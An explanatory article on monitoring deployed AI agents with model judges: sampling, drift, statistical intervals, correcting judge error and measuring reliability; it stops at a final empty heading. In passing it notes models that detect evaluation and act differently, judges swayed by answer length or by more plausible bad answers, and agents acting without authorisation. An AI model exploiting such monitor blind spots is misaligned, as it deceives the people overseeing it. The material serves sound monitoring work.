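# Continuous scoring of AI agents as a measure of risk: reliability metrics, drift detection and validity

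## What continuous scoring is and what it is meant to show

Continuous scoring monitors AI agents in everyday use. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as search, code or a database. A second AI model grades some of what the agent does while it works. Software plots the average grade over time and alerts someone when it falls. Vendors offer continuous scoring for safety as well as quality, so people may also take a falling average as a sign that harm has become more likely.

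Software firms monitored their running systems long before they began scoring AI agents. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the practice from the quality-assurance routines of the late 2000s, through similar routines for machine learning, to today's growing market in tools for generative AI. The newer element is the grader. A simple program can count how often a web server fails to answer, but an AI agent's reply to a customer can be prompt, polite and wrong, and few companies can pay people to read every reply.

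*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of practitioners with case-study interviews, found that 74% of respondents relied on human checks and 52% on model graders, with 39% combining the two. Every interviewed team that used a model grader also kept human reviewers. The figures cover evaluation in general, so they do not show how many teams keep a running score.

### One refund, from request to alert

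Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a pair of headphones arrived broken and asks for a $60 refund. The shop and its numbers are made up, but the checks that follow come from a refund case in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

The shop's agent looks up the refund policy, verifies the customer's identity, issues the refund and sends a confirmation. This single attempt at the task is a *run*. The *trace* is the record of the run: the messages, tool calls, tool results and final reply. A trace can differ from the outcome. For example, the agent may tell the customer that the money is on its way when the payment system has no record of the refund, so confirming the outcome requires checking the payment system.

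Anthropic's example therefore splits the checking between ordinary code and a language model. The code checks the database for a resolved ticket and a processed refund, and searches the trace for the required tool calls, including a refund of no more than $100. The language model assesses questions that code handles badly, such as whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly, and based its reply on the policy it looked up. Written criteria of this kind make up a *rubric*, and a language model that applies them to an output or a trace is a *judge*.

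*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) writes the judge as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the thing being judged (in this case the trace), C is the context, such as the rubric or a model answer, and ŷ is the verdict. In this basic form the verdict depends only on x and C, so it stays the same even if the payment provider rejects the refund an hour later. Some judges compare two answers and pick the better one, but a chart needs an absolute grade for each run.

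Commercial tools handle the remaining steps. Google Cloud's *Continuous evaluation with online monitors*, a guide to the company's agent platform, describes a loop that typically starts every ten minutes. It samples live traces, scores them and exports the scores to a chart. The user chooses what percentage of traffic to score, can cap the number of traces scored per round, and can open any scored trace to read the reasons for its grade. *Set up and monitor online evaluation*, from the monitoring software company Grafana, describes a similar product. With its sample prompt, the judge gives a grade from 1 to 5 based on accuracy, helpfulness and clarity. The user sets the threshold that turns this grade into a pass or a fail, and the judge cannot change it.

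Say the agent handles 2,000 refund requests a day and the shop scores one in ten. On Monday, 184 of the 200 scored runs pass, or 92%. The next day the pass rate falls to 88%, or 176 runs. Pass rates like these, recorded over time, form a *score series*, though a careful team may weight and correct them before plotting. Grafana gives the example of an alert that is triggered when fewer than 90% of evaluations pass. With that setting, the team on duty would get a message about Tuesday's pass rate.

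Someone now opens the failing traces and decides, run by run, whether the judge was right. A verdict from a human or another trusted source is a *reference label*, and nobody can check the judge without such labels. Live traffic comes with very few of them. Rao and colleagues, drawing on three workshops and a review of 87 papers, list the lack of good reference data among the main barriers to monitoring whether a system still works as intended.

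The alert is meant to catch what Google Cloud calls "quality drift", an observable decrease in agent performance over time caused by changes in user behaviour or external data. *Drift* in general means a lasting change, as opposed to chance variation. Google's list of causes leaves out a new version of the model behind the agent, an edited prompt, and any change in the judge. Grafana's guide does not use the term, but directs users to regressions after prompt changes and to drops in the pass rate compared with the previous period. Guides like these are good evidence of what the products compute, but they contain no data on how often the drops that the products flag are real.

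### Before release, in use and on a schedule

*Live scoring* is the grading of a sample of real runs while the agent is in use. Microsoft's documentation for its Foundry platform lists it alongside two other settings for a judge: evaluation before release, and scheduled evaluation on test datasets, whose stated purpose is to detect drift.

Before release, the shop tests a new version of its agent on a collection of prepared cases. This is the only stage at which the team can stop a bad change before it reaches customers. The old and new versions get the same requests, each case can run many times, and the right answers are known in advance. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. The weak point is coverage, since the tests include only cases that somebody thought of. Rao and colleagues add that some models can detect when they are being evaluated,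 so they may behave differently in use.

Live scoring covers the requests that customers actually make, including those nobody foresaw, and it tests the same servers, prompts and tools that customers get. However, the judge reads the trace only after the customer has received the reply, and possibly a payment.

A *fixed test set* is an unchanging set of tasks that the shop re-runs on a schedule, such as every night. It may contain the same cases that the team used before release, but because it runs on a schedule, it can expose a change that nobody at the shop made, such as an update by the supplier of the underlying model. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) justifies repeating such tests on the grounds that a single benchmark score describes only one moment, while models, prompts and data keep changing. Because the tasks stay the same, a fall in the nightly score cannot come from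 a change in the customers. A live score can fall even when the agent has not changed, for example when many difficult requests arrive after a holiday.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error that the company's evaluations did not detect. From 5 August 2025, the error sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. After a routine load-balancing change on 29 August, the share rose, reaching 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. The evaluations missed the decline in quality partly because the model often recovered well from isolated mistakes. A test set can expose a routing error only if its requests take the same route as customers' requests. Anthropic decided to run its quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users.

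In the later case, the problem was the choice of tasks. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction, shipped on 16 April 2026, that told the company's coding agent to keep its messages short. Anthropic had tested the instruction internally for several weeks and found no regression in the evaluations it ran. While investigating users' complaints, it ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop, and it withdrew the instruction on 20 April. In both cases, the search for a cause began because users reported problems, not because a chart showed a decline. Both accounts come from the company itself, and neither includes a test of how well a judge on live traffic would have done.

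### The argument in five premises

Back at the shop, the alert has gone off. For the team to conclude that harm has become more likely, five things have to be true:

1. The scored sample stands for all runs.
2. The judge's score follows the intended property.
3. The judge itself stays the same.
4. The team can tell a real fall from chance, and in time.
5. Such falls come before harm.

If any one of these five does not hold, the alert gives no reason to expect harm, though harm may still occur. Strong evidence for four of them does not make up for the lack of the fifth. Even if each were 90% certain and independent of the others, the probability that all five hold would be only about 59%.

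Sampling settings can make the scored runs unrepresentative of the rest. Google Cloud's tool lets users filter runs by properties such as duration and cap the number of traces per round. Under a cap, the tool scores a smaller share of runs in a busy hour than in a quiet one. If fraudulent refund requests arrive in bursts, it scores the smallest share of runs during those bursts.

A judge's verdicts can also depend on things other than the *construct*, the property a team wants the score to measure. A score has *validity* to the extent that it supports the conclusion drawn from it. The shop's construct might be compliance with its refund policy. *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (2026) cites earlier studies in which verdicts shifted with the length of an answer, the order of the candidates and the identity of the model, none of which bears on compliance.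 An update that made the agent give longer answers could raise its score while compliance fell.

A judge that never changes can still come to measure the construct less well. *PromptOps* (2026) describes how a fixed judge comes to disagree with the human standard because users behave differently, the company's policy changes or new kinds of case arrive. The shop would face this if it began to sell subscriptions and kept its old rubric. *PromptOps* calls this loss of agreement "judge drift". The term is also used more narrowly to mean a change over time in how the judge scores the same outputs, and this is the sense that matters for the third premise.

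Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, says that continuous scoring implicitly assumes the judge stays the same, so that a falling score means the product is getting worse. But the judge is usually a model that the company reaches over a network, and its supplier can update it without notice. A team that misreads a falling score may withdraw a healthy agent, or wrongly blame the judge and keep a bad one. Grafana's product labels the judge's model separately from the agent's, so users can see when the model's name changes, but not when the supplier alters the model under the same name. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) argues for treating the judge as an instrument that needs upkeep, whose owners must keep showing that it is accurate as the agent and the traffic change. The support comes from observational studies of systems in use, without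 a controlled comparison, but the advice hardly needs stronger evidence.

The line also moves by chance. If the agent's true pass rate stays at 92%, a sample of 200 independent runs will still fall below 90% on roughly one day in eight. An alert when nothing has changed is a *false alarm*. The shop can reduce false alarms by lowering the threshold to, say, 85%, but this lengthens the *detection delay*, the time or the number of scored runs between a change and the alert. Faults that affect few runs are hard to detect. Anthropic's routing error began at 0.8% of traffic. At that rate, a sample of 200 would contain one or two affected runs, compared with about 32 at 16%.

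All of this concerns whether the agent has become worse at something. A measure of quality records how well the runs meet a standard, usually on average, whereas a measure of risk concerns how likely harm is and how severe it would be, which can depend on a handful of runs. For example, one refund to an impostor could do the shop more harm than fifty curt replies, yet lower its average score far less.

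Rao and colleagues separate monitoring whether a system works as intended from monitoring its security and its compliance. Grafana also sells judges for riskier failures. One fails a run if the agent takes a consequential outside action, such as sending, deleting or deploying something, without apparent authorisation from the user. The company describes the result as a signal from the trace, not as evidence of a complete security control. The judge assesses an action only after the agent has taken it, so it can warn only about later runs. Such a warning depends on lesser failures tending to come before serious ones.

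Even if a fall in the score warns of harm, a steady score rules harm out only if harm never arrives without a fall first. The short-message instruction in Claude Code, for example, went out to users after weeks in which the scores had shown nothing wrong, and it reduced quality, though it did not cause a disaster.

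## How a score over time is computed

Each point on the shop's chart is an estimate. The team chooses what to score and which grader to use, then scores a sample of runs, averages the scores and adds an interval showing how uncertain the average is. These choices can make the score fall when the agent has not changed, or hide a real decline.

### What to score, and with which grader

The team can score the final reply, a single step or the whole trace. A judge that reads only the reply will probably pass a run in which the agent promises a refund but the payment failed. Grafana's *Configure online evaluation* describes a product in which the user writes a template to choose which parts of the trace the judge receives. The template has separate slots for the reply, the tool calls and the tool results. If the user leaves out the tool results, the judge cannot detect the failed payment.

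Scoring each step helps locate faults, such as repeatedly looking up the wrong policy, but it can also fail a run for taking an unexpected route. AWS's announcement *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations is now generally available* (2026) describes comparing a run with an expected sequence of tool calls as one option for users. An agent that verified the customer's identity before looking up the policy, instead of afterwards, would fail a strict check of this kind even if it issued the right refund. Anthropic mentions an agent that found a better solution for the user but failed the evaluation as written.

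A team can also score a session, which AWS defines as a group of related interactions from a single user or workflow. If a customer has to ask three times, each reply may look reasonable on its own, and only a score for the session reflects the wasted effort.

The grader can be code, a judge or a human. Code handled the definite questions in the refund example. It is cheap enough to run on everything and gives the same verdict every time. Grafana's code graders, for example, check whether a reply matches a text pattern, follows a required format or stays within a length limit. Human verdicts cost the most, so it makes sense to save them for checking the judge.

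A judge can return a pass or a fail, or a grade on a scale such as 1 to 5. A scale keeps more information. If most replies slip from 5 to 4, the average grade falls, while a pass rate with a pass mark of 4 doesn't change. But an average of 4.0 can come from 200 replies that all earned a 4, or from 150 that earned a 5 and 50 that earned a 1. That difference matters to anyone worried about harm, and it shows in the pass rate, which is 100% in the first case and 75% in the second. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that language models tend to avoid extreme categories when they judge. If a judge gives a 2 where a human would give a 1, the worst runs lower the average less than they should.

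### Sampling, averaging and intervals

The shop scores 200 of the day's 2,000 runs. The plain average of those scores can estimate the average for all 2,000 if every run has the same chance of being selected. If a filter limits which runs can be selected, the average describes only the matching runs.

The score also depends on what the tool samples. Grafana's sampling rules select single outputs, whereas AWS's *Evaluation types* describes sampling by session. If the shop scores one reply in ten, a customer who receives ten replies has a 65% chance that at least one is scored, compared with 10% for a customer who receives one. Long conversations therefore count for more in an average over replies, and since conversations often run long because something has gone wrong, that average may well look worse than an average over customers. Either average can be useful, but switching between them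 shifts the plotted score.

On Monday, 184 of the 200 scored runs passed, or 92%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats scored items as a random sample from a much larger population and estimates how far the sample's average is likely to be from the population's. For passes and fails, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the pass rate and n is the number of items. Monday's standard error is 1.9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so Monday's runs from about 88% to 96%. Tuesday's pass rate was 88%, with an interval from about 83.5% to 92.5%. The standard error of the difference between the two days is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which gives a 95% interval from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 2. Because this interval includes zero, the team cannot tell from these two days alone whether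 the agent's underlying pass rate changed.

*evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, says that researchers have largely reported evaluation scores as if they were exact measurements.

The formula also fails for small samples, because it relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which describes how averages behave when samples are large. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using the CLT with fewer than a few hundred data points, and one of its examples is a tool-use test with 20 questions. If an agent passes all 20, the formula gives a standard error of zero, so the interval has no width. An exact binomial calculation gives an interval from about 83% to 100%.

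### Runs that are not independent

All these intervals assume that runs are independent, but runs from the same user or task usually are not. A customer whose order is missing from the database may ask about it four times, and the agent may fail each time for the same reason. Suppose the 200 scored runs come from 50 customers with four runs each, and each customer's runs always pass or fail together. The shop then has only 50 independent observations, so Monday's standard error doubles to 3.8 points and the interval widens to roughly 84.5% to 99.5%.

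Real data usually fall between full dependence and none. Miller accounts for this with the clustered standard error, which adds a term to the usual variance for every pair of items in the same group. The term is positive when both items score above the average or both score below it, so groups that pass or fail together widen the interval. In his calculations with Anthropic's models, the adjustment tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, from 0.44 to 1.34. It nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in many languages, but added only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

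The shop cannot guess which of these cases it resembles, so it has to store a customer or session identifier with each score. Similarly, five verdicts on the same run should not be counted as five separate runs.

On a fixed test set, the team can subtract each task's score last night from its score tonight and compute the standard error of those differences. This pairing removes much of the variation due to differences in task difficulty. If the scores on the two nights have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference, according to Miller's formula. Running each task several times also averages out the agent's variation between attempts.

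### A changing mix of tasks

A perfectly sampled average can still mislead when the mix of requests changes. Suppose 80% of the shop's requests are easy and the agent passes 95% of them. The other 20% are hard, and it passes 60%. The average is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88%. After a holiday, hard requests grow to 40% of traffic, and the average falls to 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 60 = 81%, even though the agent's pass rate on each type of request is unchanged. If the agent had improved to 96% on easy requests and 63% on hard ones, the average would still have fallen, to 82.8%.

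The opposite error, in which the agent gets worse at some task but the score barely moves, is worse for anyone who uses the chart as a warning. Suppose 2% of requests concern gift cards, and the agent's pass rate on them falls from 95% to 45%. The overall pass rate falls by only one point. In a daily sample of 200 runs, about four involve gift cards, so the drop adds about two failures a day, which is well within the chance variation of the total.

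Scoring each category separately is the first step in fixing both problems. The shop also needs to sample gift card requests more heavily. Only 40 of its 2,000 daily requests concern gift cards, so it can score all of them with 36 extra judgements a day. Gift card passes would then fall from about 38 a day to about 18, a drop too large to be mistaken for chance.

To get a single line again, the team multiplies each category's pass rate by a fixed share and adds up the results. With shares fixed at 80% and 20%, the score after the holiday is still 88%, because neither category's pass rate has changed. The fixed shares also correct for scoring every gift-card request, which makes those requests a far larger part of the sample than of the traffic. The gift-card collapse still lowers the total by only one point, so that category needs its own line and its own alert.

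The reweighted score shows whether the agent has changed, while the raw score of 81% reflects that more customers are getting bad service. If failed refund requests do harm, there is more harm after the holiday than before it, whatever the cause. A team interested in risk should therefore keep both scores.

Reweighting corrects only for shifts between defined categories. If the hard requests get harder, the score for that category falls and the agent appears to have declined. New kinds of request, such as questions about subscriptions, have no share in the old mix, so the team has to choose one, and scores from before that change are no longer comparable with scores from after it.

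### Composite scores

Many teams want one number that covers several qualities. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP02 Evaluate and track ongoing agent performance* recommends scoring an agent on output quality, safety, efficiency and business results, with weights that suit the use. The score for a customer-support agent, for example, might give satisfaction more weight than efficiency. According to the guide, combining several judge prompts is more reliable than using any single one.

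It offers no data for this claim, but the claim is plausible. If several prompts measure much the same thing and their errors are independent, averaging the scores cancels some of the errors. Fewer cancel if one model answers all the prompts, because it may misread a trace the same way each time.

When the parts of a composite score measure different things, a gain in one can offset a loss in another. For example, the shop's composite might give 70% of the weight to customer satisfaction and 30% to compliance with the refund policy. Suppose an update leads the agent to approve refunds that the policy forbids, so satisfaction rises from 80 to 86 and compliance falls from 96 to 82. The composite is 84.8 both before the update (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 96) and after it (0.7 × 86 + 0.3 × 82).

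Opposite moves like this are not much of a coincidence, because the same change in behaviour causes both. With these weights, each point gained in satisfaction cancels a loss of 2.3 points in compliance, whether or not anyone at the shop would accept that trade. The team could instead count a run as passed only if it passes every check. High satisfaction could then no longer offset a violation within one run, but across runs a drop in curt replies could still offset a rise in forbidden refunds. A composite may be enough for a summary to management, but for a warning the team needs the separate scores.

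### Correcting for the judge's errors

So far the judge's verdicts have counted as the truth. In fact the judge fails some good outputs and passes some bad ones. Let θ be the true pass rate, the share of outputs that a careful human would pass. Let *a* be the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and *b* the share of bad outputs that it passes. The observed pass rate p is then, on average,

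p = aθ + b(1 − θ) = b + (a − b)θ.

If a judge passes 95% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones, a true rate of 90% produces a measured rate of 0.95 × 90 + 0.30 × 10 = 88.5%. If the true rate falls to 80%, the measured rate is 0.95 × 80 + 0.30 × 20 = 82%. The chart shows a fall of 6.5 points instead of 10 because every change in the true rate is multiplied by the difference between the judge's two pass rates, *a* − *b* = 0.65. This judge also overstates true rates below about 86% and understates those above.

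As long as *a* and *b* stay the same and *a* is larger, the uncorrected line moves in the right direction, though falls look smaller than they are. A team that only wants to know whether the agent is getting worse might therefore leave it uncorrected. However, an absolute threshold on the uncorrected score is not the same threshold on the true pass rate. With this judge, a flawless agent would score 95%, and an alert set at 90% corresponds to a true pass rate of 92.3%.

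Solving the equation for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p − b) / (a − b).

For the two observed rates, the formula gives (88.5 − 30)/0.65 = 90% and (82 − 30)/0.65 = 80%. This Rogan–Gladen correction is named after the two researchers who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judges and adds an interval. The interval has to allow for two sources of chance, because the team estimates p from the scored runs, and *a* and *b* from a separate batch that both a human and the judge have graded.

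The correction makes the interval much wider. Suppose the shop estimates *a* from 100 good outputs and *b* from 100 bad ones. At a true rate of 90%, a daily sample of 200 gives a corrected estimate of 90%, plus or minus about 9 points, compared with plus or minus 4 for the raw score. Scoring all 2,000 runs only narrows the corrected interval to plus or minus about 6 points, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the labels.

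Finding 100 bad outputs is hard when the agent gets nine in ten right. The team cannot take them only from runs the judge marked as failures, because the judge would then appear to catch every bad output. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot of perhaps ten good and ten bad outputs, then using the error rates from the pilot to decide how many more of each to label.

In 10,000 simulated repetitions for each of 21 true rates, intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the errors happened to cancel. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. A second test used Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on pairs of model answers, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. There, the corrected intervals contained the human result in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

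A team with human labels could also drop the judge and average the labels directly. Lee and colleagues worked out the condition under which the corrected judge gives a more precise answer for the same number of labels. By their formula, at a true pass rate of 90%, a judge must be right about 93% of the time on both good and bad outputs. None of the seven judges they examined on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although the strongest came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark. This comparison assumes that the team uses its labels once, but a team that keeps a running chart can label one batch and apply the same *a* and *b* for weeks.

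### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced another method, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. It dispenses with separate error rates and measures the average gap between human and judge:

estimate = judge's average over all runs + average of (human score − judge score) on a labelled subset.

Suppose the judge scores all 2,000 of a day's runs and passes 82%. Reviewers label 100 of these runs, chosen at random, and pass 80, while the judge passes 82 of the same 100. The reviewers' pass rate is 2 points lower than the judge's, so the estimated pass rate for all 2,000 runs is 82 − 2 = 80%. The method also works for grades from 1 to 5, because it needs only the difference between the reviewer's score and the judge's.

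The table below compares the options for that day, using the earlier error rates and assuming the labels turn out exactly as expected. The widths are approximate.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw average, 2,000 runs | 82% | ± 2 points |
| Human labels only, 100 runs | 80% | ± 8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, same 100 labels | 80% | ± 9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, same 100 labels | 80% | ± 6 points |

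The raw average has the narrowest interval, but it just misses the true rate of 80%. Scoring more runs would narrow the interval further, but it would still be centered on the wrong rate.

Chen and colleagues prove that the ranking of the last two rows holds generally. If the labelled runs are a random subset, prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. It is also unbiased however bad the judge is, though a bad judge can make it less precise than using the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by weighting the judge's contribution by λ. At λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels, at λ = 1 it is the original method, and the software chooses the λ that minimises the variance. According to the paper, this estimate is essentially never worse than fixing λ at 0 or 1.

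The labelled subset needs to be random for the gap between the judge's scores and the reviewers' labels to represent all the traffic. If reviewers label only the runs that customers complained about, the gap applies only to those runs. If the team has adjusted its rubric until the judge agreed with those 100 labels, the gap will be smaller on the labelled runs than in the rest of the traffic.

Labels and scores can also apply to different units, for instance when reviewers grade single steps but the chart shows whole runs. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts prediction-powered inference to a similar mismatch in search results, where people grade single documents but the metric applies to a whole query. The paper tests the adapted method on a public benchmark and in a live comparison of two systems.

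### When a correction goes stale

With either method, a team may be tempted to label once and reuse the correction for months. For prediction-powered inference, this fails as soon as the true pass rate changes. With the example judge, the gap between human and judge is +1.5 points at a true rate of 90% and −2 points at 80%. If a team measured the gap at 90% and kept using it after the true rate fell to 80%, it would add 1.5 points to the judge's score of 82% and estimate 83.5%. The corrected score would fall by 6.5 points, the same as the raw score, instead of the true 10, because a fixed gap shifts every score by the same amount.

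In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, the true rate was 50% in the scored data and ranged from 25% to 75% in the labelled data. The Rogan–Gladen correction stayed unbiased throughout, whereas the prediction-powered estimate was biased whenever the two rates differed. Rogan–Gladen is therefore the better choice for a team that can afford only one batch of labels, provided that *a* and *b* stay constant.

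The judge's error rates may change even if the judge stays the same. A judge may pass more bad answers on hard requests than on easy ones, in which case a change in the mix of tasks changes *b*, the share of bad answers it passes. A new version of the agent can have the same effect. Suppose the judge always passes 95% of good answers. An update lowers the agent's true pass rate from 90% to 80% but also makes its bad answers more plausible, so the judge now passes 70% of them instead of 30%. The observed pass rate rises from 88.5% to 90%. If we correct both figures using the old error rates, the agent appears to have improved from 90% to 92.3%.

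*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal in real data. Two judges graded the answers of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to exam questions in mathematics and biology, and Fiedler computed *a* − *b* for each combination. In mathematics, the values for the two models were fairly close. In biology, one judge had a value of 0.09 on Gemma's answers, little better than guessing, and 0.38 on Qwen's. The other judge had 0.18 and 0.53. In one comparison with shared error rates, the corrected estimate ranked the two models in the wrong order with high confidence.

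These were exam answers from two different models, so the study does not show how much error rates change between versions of one agent. But the same mechanism applies, because a chart that spans an update also uses one judge to compare two systems. Fiedler shows that the bias from a mismatch in error rates grows in proportion to 1/(*a* − *b*), so it is largest when the judge is weak. In his simulations with a weak judge, a large enough mismatch made the corrected comparison worse than the raw one.

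He recommends estimating *a* − *b* separately for each system and checking whether the difference between the values is small relative to its uncertainty. An interval that includes zero does not prove that the error rates are equal, since a small batch of labels can miss a real difference. The shop would therefore need to label some outputs from every new version of the agent, losing part of the saving that made a reusable correction attractive. Prediction-powered inference with fresh random labels avoids the problem because each new batch is used to measure the current gap, whatever its cause. At 100 labels a day, this requires 36,500 human labels a year.

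## What it means for an agent to be reliable

Even a perfectly corrected pass rate is an average, so two very different agents can have the same one. Suppose the shop tries two agents that each pass 80% of refund requests. The first is erratic and has an 80% chance of succeeding on any request. The second is steady and always succeeds on 80% of requests but always fails on the rest, say those where the customer paid partly with a gift card. The shop can send the gift-card orders to its staff and leave everything else to the steady agent. It can't divide the work this way with the erratic agent, which may fail on any request.

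In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set out to measure an agent's reliability separately from how often it succeeds. They define *agent reliability* as how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely an agent behaves. They took these four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers assess how badly a system can fail separately from how often it fails.

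### One success in several runs, or success in all of them

If an agent passes a task with probability p and its runs are independent, then

chance of at least one success in k runs = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

chance of success in all k runs = pᵏ

The literature calls these pass@k and pass^k. Over five runs, the erratic agent succeeds at least once on 99.97% of tasks (pass@5) but all five times on only 33% (pass^5). The steady agent scores 80% on both measures, so it ranks below the erratic agent on pass@5 and far above it on pass^5.

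Pass@k suits work where someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, as when a programmer runs tests on five versions of a function. An agent handling refund requests gets one attempt at each, and the shop is responsible for all of them, so pass^k suits this work better.

In practice p is unknown and has to come from a limited number of runs. *Think Before You Act* (2026) gives the usual estimates for a task with c successes in n runs:

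pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If an agent passes four runs out of five, there are ten ways to choose three of them, and four of the ten contain no failure, so pass^3 is 40%. Cubing the observed rate of 0.8 would give 51%, but this method overstates the true figure on average.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces the pass@k estimate to the paper that introduced Codex, a model for writing code, and points out that the estimate treats every run as an independent draw. A second try within the same conversation is not independent, because the agent can see its failed first attempt and the customer's complaint about it.

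The two measures can differ as much in real tests as in the made-up case. *El Agente Gráfico* (2026) reports both for agents that carry out scientific calculations. With the model gpt-4.1, the agent passed 81% of single runs. It passed at least one of ten runs on every task, but all ten on only 11% of tasks. If every task had the same 81% pass rate, the chance of passing all ten runs would be 0.81¹⁰, or 12%, so the failures seem to have been spread across tasks much as they are for the erratic agent. With gpt-5, the agent passed 94% of single runs, at least one of ten runs on every task, and all ten on 53% of tasks. The results also depend heavily on the standard for a pass. When the numerical part of the answer had to be perfect, gpt-5's rate of passing three runs out of three fell from 83% to 54%.

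One run per task can't reveal any of this. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, split the uncertainty of an average pass rate into two parts. For M tasks with N runs each,

variance of the average = (variance of p between tasks + average of p(1 − p)/N) / M

For the erratic agent, p is 0.8 on every task, so the variance between tasks is zero and all the uncertainty comes from the runs. For the steady agent, p is either 0 or 1, so all the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the sample. With 100 tasks and one run each, the standard error of the pass rate is 4 points for both agents. With five runs each, it shrinks to 1.8 points for the erratic agent but stays at 4 for the steady one. Live traffic is mostly different requests with one run each, so the shop's overall pass rate would look the same with either agent.

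### Outcome consistency

Rabanser and colleagues turn this contrast into a score. A result that is a pass with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is largest, at 1/4, when p is one half. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives

1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

Outcome consistency is the average of this over all tasks. The erratic agent gets (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 on every task. The steady agent gets 1 both on the tasks it always passes and on those it always fails, so its average is 1.

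The formula in the February 2026 preprint divided each task's variance by p(1 − p), which is in effect the same variance, so a task that the agent passed four times in five scored the same as one it passed three times in five. Readers spotted the mistake, and the current version corrects it.

A small number of runs makes an agent look more consistent than it is. If the erratic agent runs each task five times and the observed pass rates are used in the formula, its expected score is 0.49 instead of 0.36, because it will pass some tasks all five times by luck. Comparisons between agents are safe only if every agent had the same number of runs.

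The score also counts consistent failure as consistency. If an agent improves from passing a task 20% of the time to 50%, its score drops from 0.36 to 0. The score depends only on success and failure, not on what the agent said. Rabanser and colleagues mention a New York City chatbot that gave ten journalists different wrong answers to the same question. If all ten answers were wrong, p was 0 and outcome consistency was 1, the maximum, yet they list the chatbot as a case that low outcome consistency would have revealed.

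### The twelve metrics

Outcome consistency is one of twelve metrics. The last column of the table shows whether each metric needs repeated runs of the same task, runs with a deliberate alteration, or ordinary live runs.

| Dimension | Metric | Score | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² | Repeated |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 − average difference in action types between two runs | Repeated |
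| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 − average edit distance between two runs | Repeated |
| Consistency | Resources | exp(−average relative spread of cost, time and so on) | Repeated |
| Robustness | Faults | Pass rate with tool faults ÷ normal pass rate | Altered |
| Robustness | Environment | Pass rate with changed formats ÷ normal pass rate | Altered |
| Robustness | Prompt | Pass rate with reworded requests ÷ normal pass rate | Altered |
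| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between confidence and pass rate | Live |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had higher confidence | Live |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)² | Live |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of runs without a violation | Live |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 − average severity among runs with a violation | Live |

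The two metrics for actions can differ sharply. Suppose the shop's agent verifies the customer, looks up the policy, issues the refund and sends a confirmation, but on the next run looks up the policy first. Both runs contain the same mix of actions, so the score for the mix is 1. The order score uses the edit distance, which is the number of replacements, insertions and deletions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. Here that is two replacements out of four actions, so the order score is 0.5. Order matters when something interrupts a run halfway, for example after an agent has charged a card but before it has checked the stock. Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving both metrics out of the total for work where it helps for an agent to vary its approach.

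The score for resources depends on the standard deviation divided by the mean. If the standard deviation is half the mean for a task's cost and for its other resources, the score is exp(−0.5), or 0.61.

The robustness scores are ratios capped at 1. An agent whose success rate drops from 80% to 72% when customers word their requests differently scores 0.9, and so does one whose rate drops from 40% to 36%. The ratio makes agents of different ability comparable, but it doesn't show that the second agent fails most of the time even with the original wording.

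To measure predictability, testers ask the agent after each task how sure it is, from 0 to 100, that it succeeded. Suppose an agent passes 80% of its runs and always reports 80% confidence. Its calibration is perfect because its confidence matches its pass rate, but the shop can't use that confidence to choose which runs to check. Discrimination measures whether confidence is higher on the runs that succeed. The Brier score, subtracted here from 1 so that higher is better, reflects both calibration and discrimination. The agent that always reports 80% gets 0.84. An agent with the same pass rate that reports 95% on its successes and 30% on its failures gets 0.98.

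### The total, and why it leaves out safety

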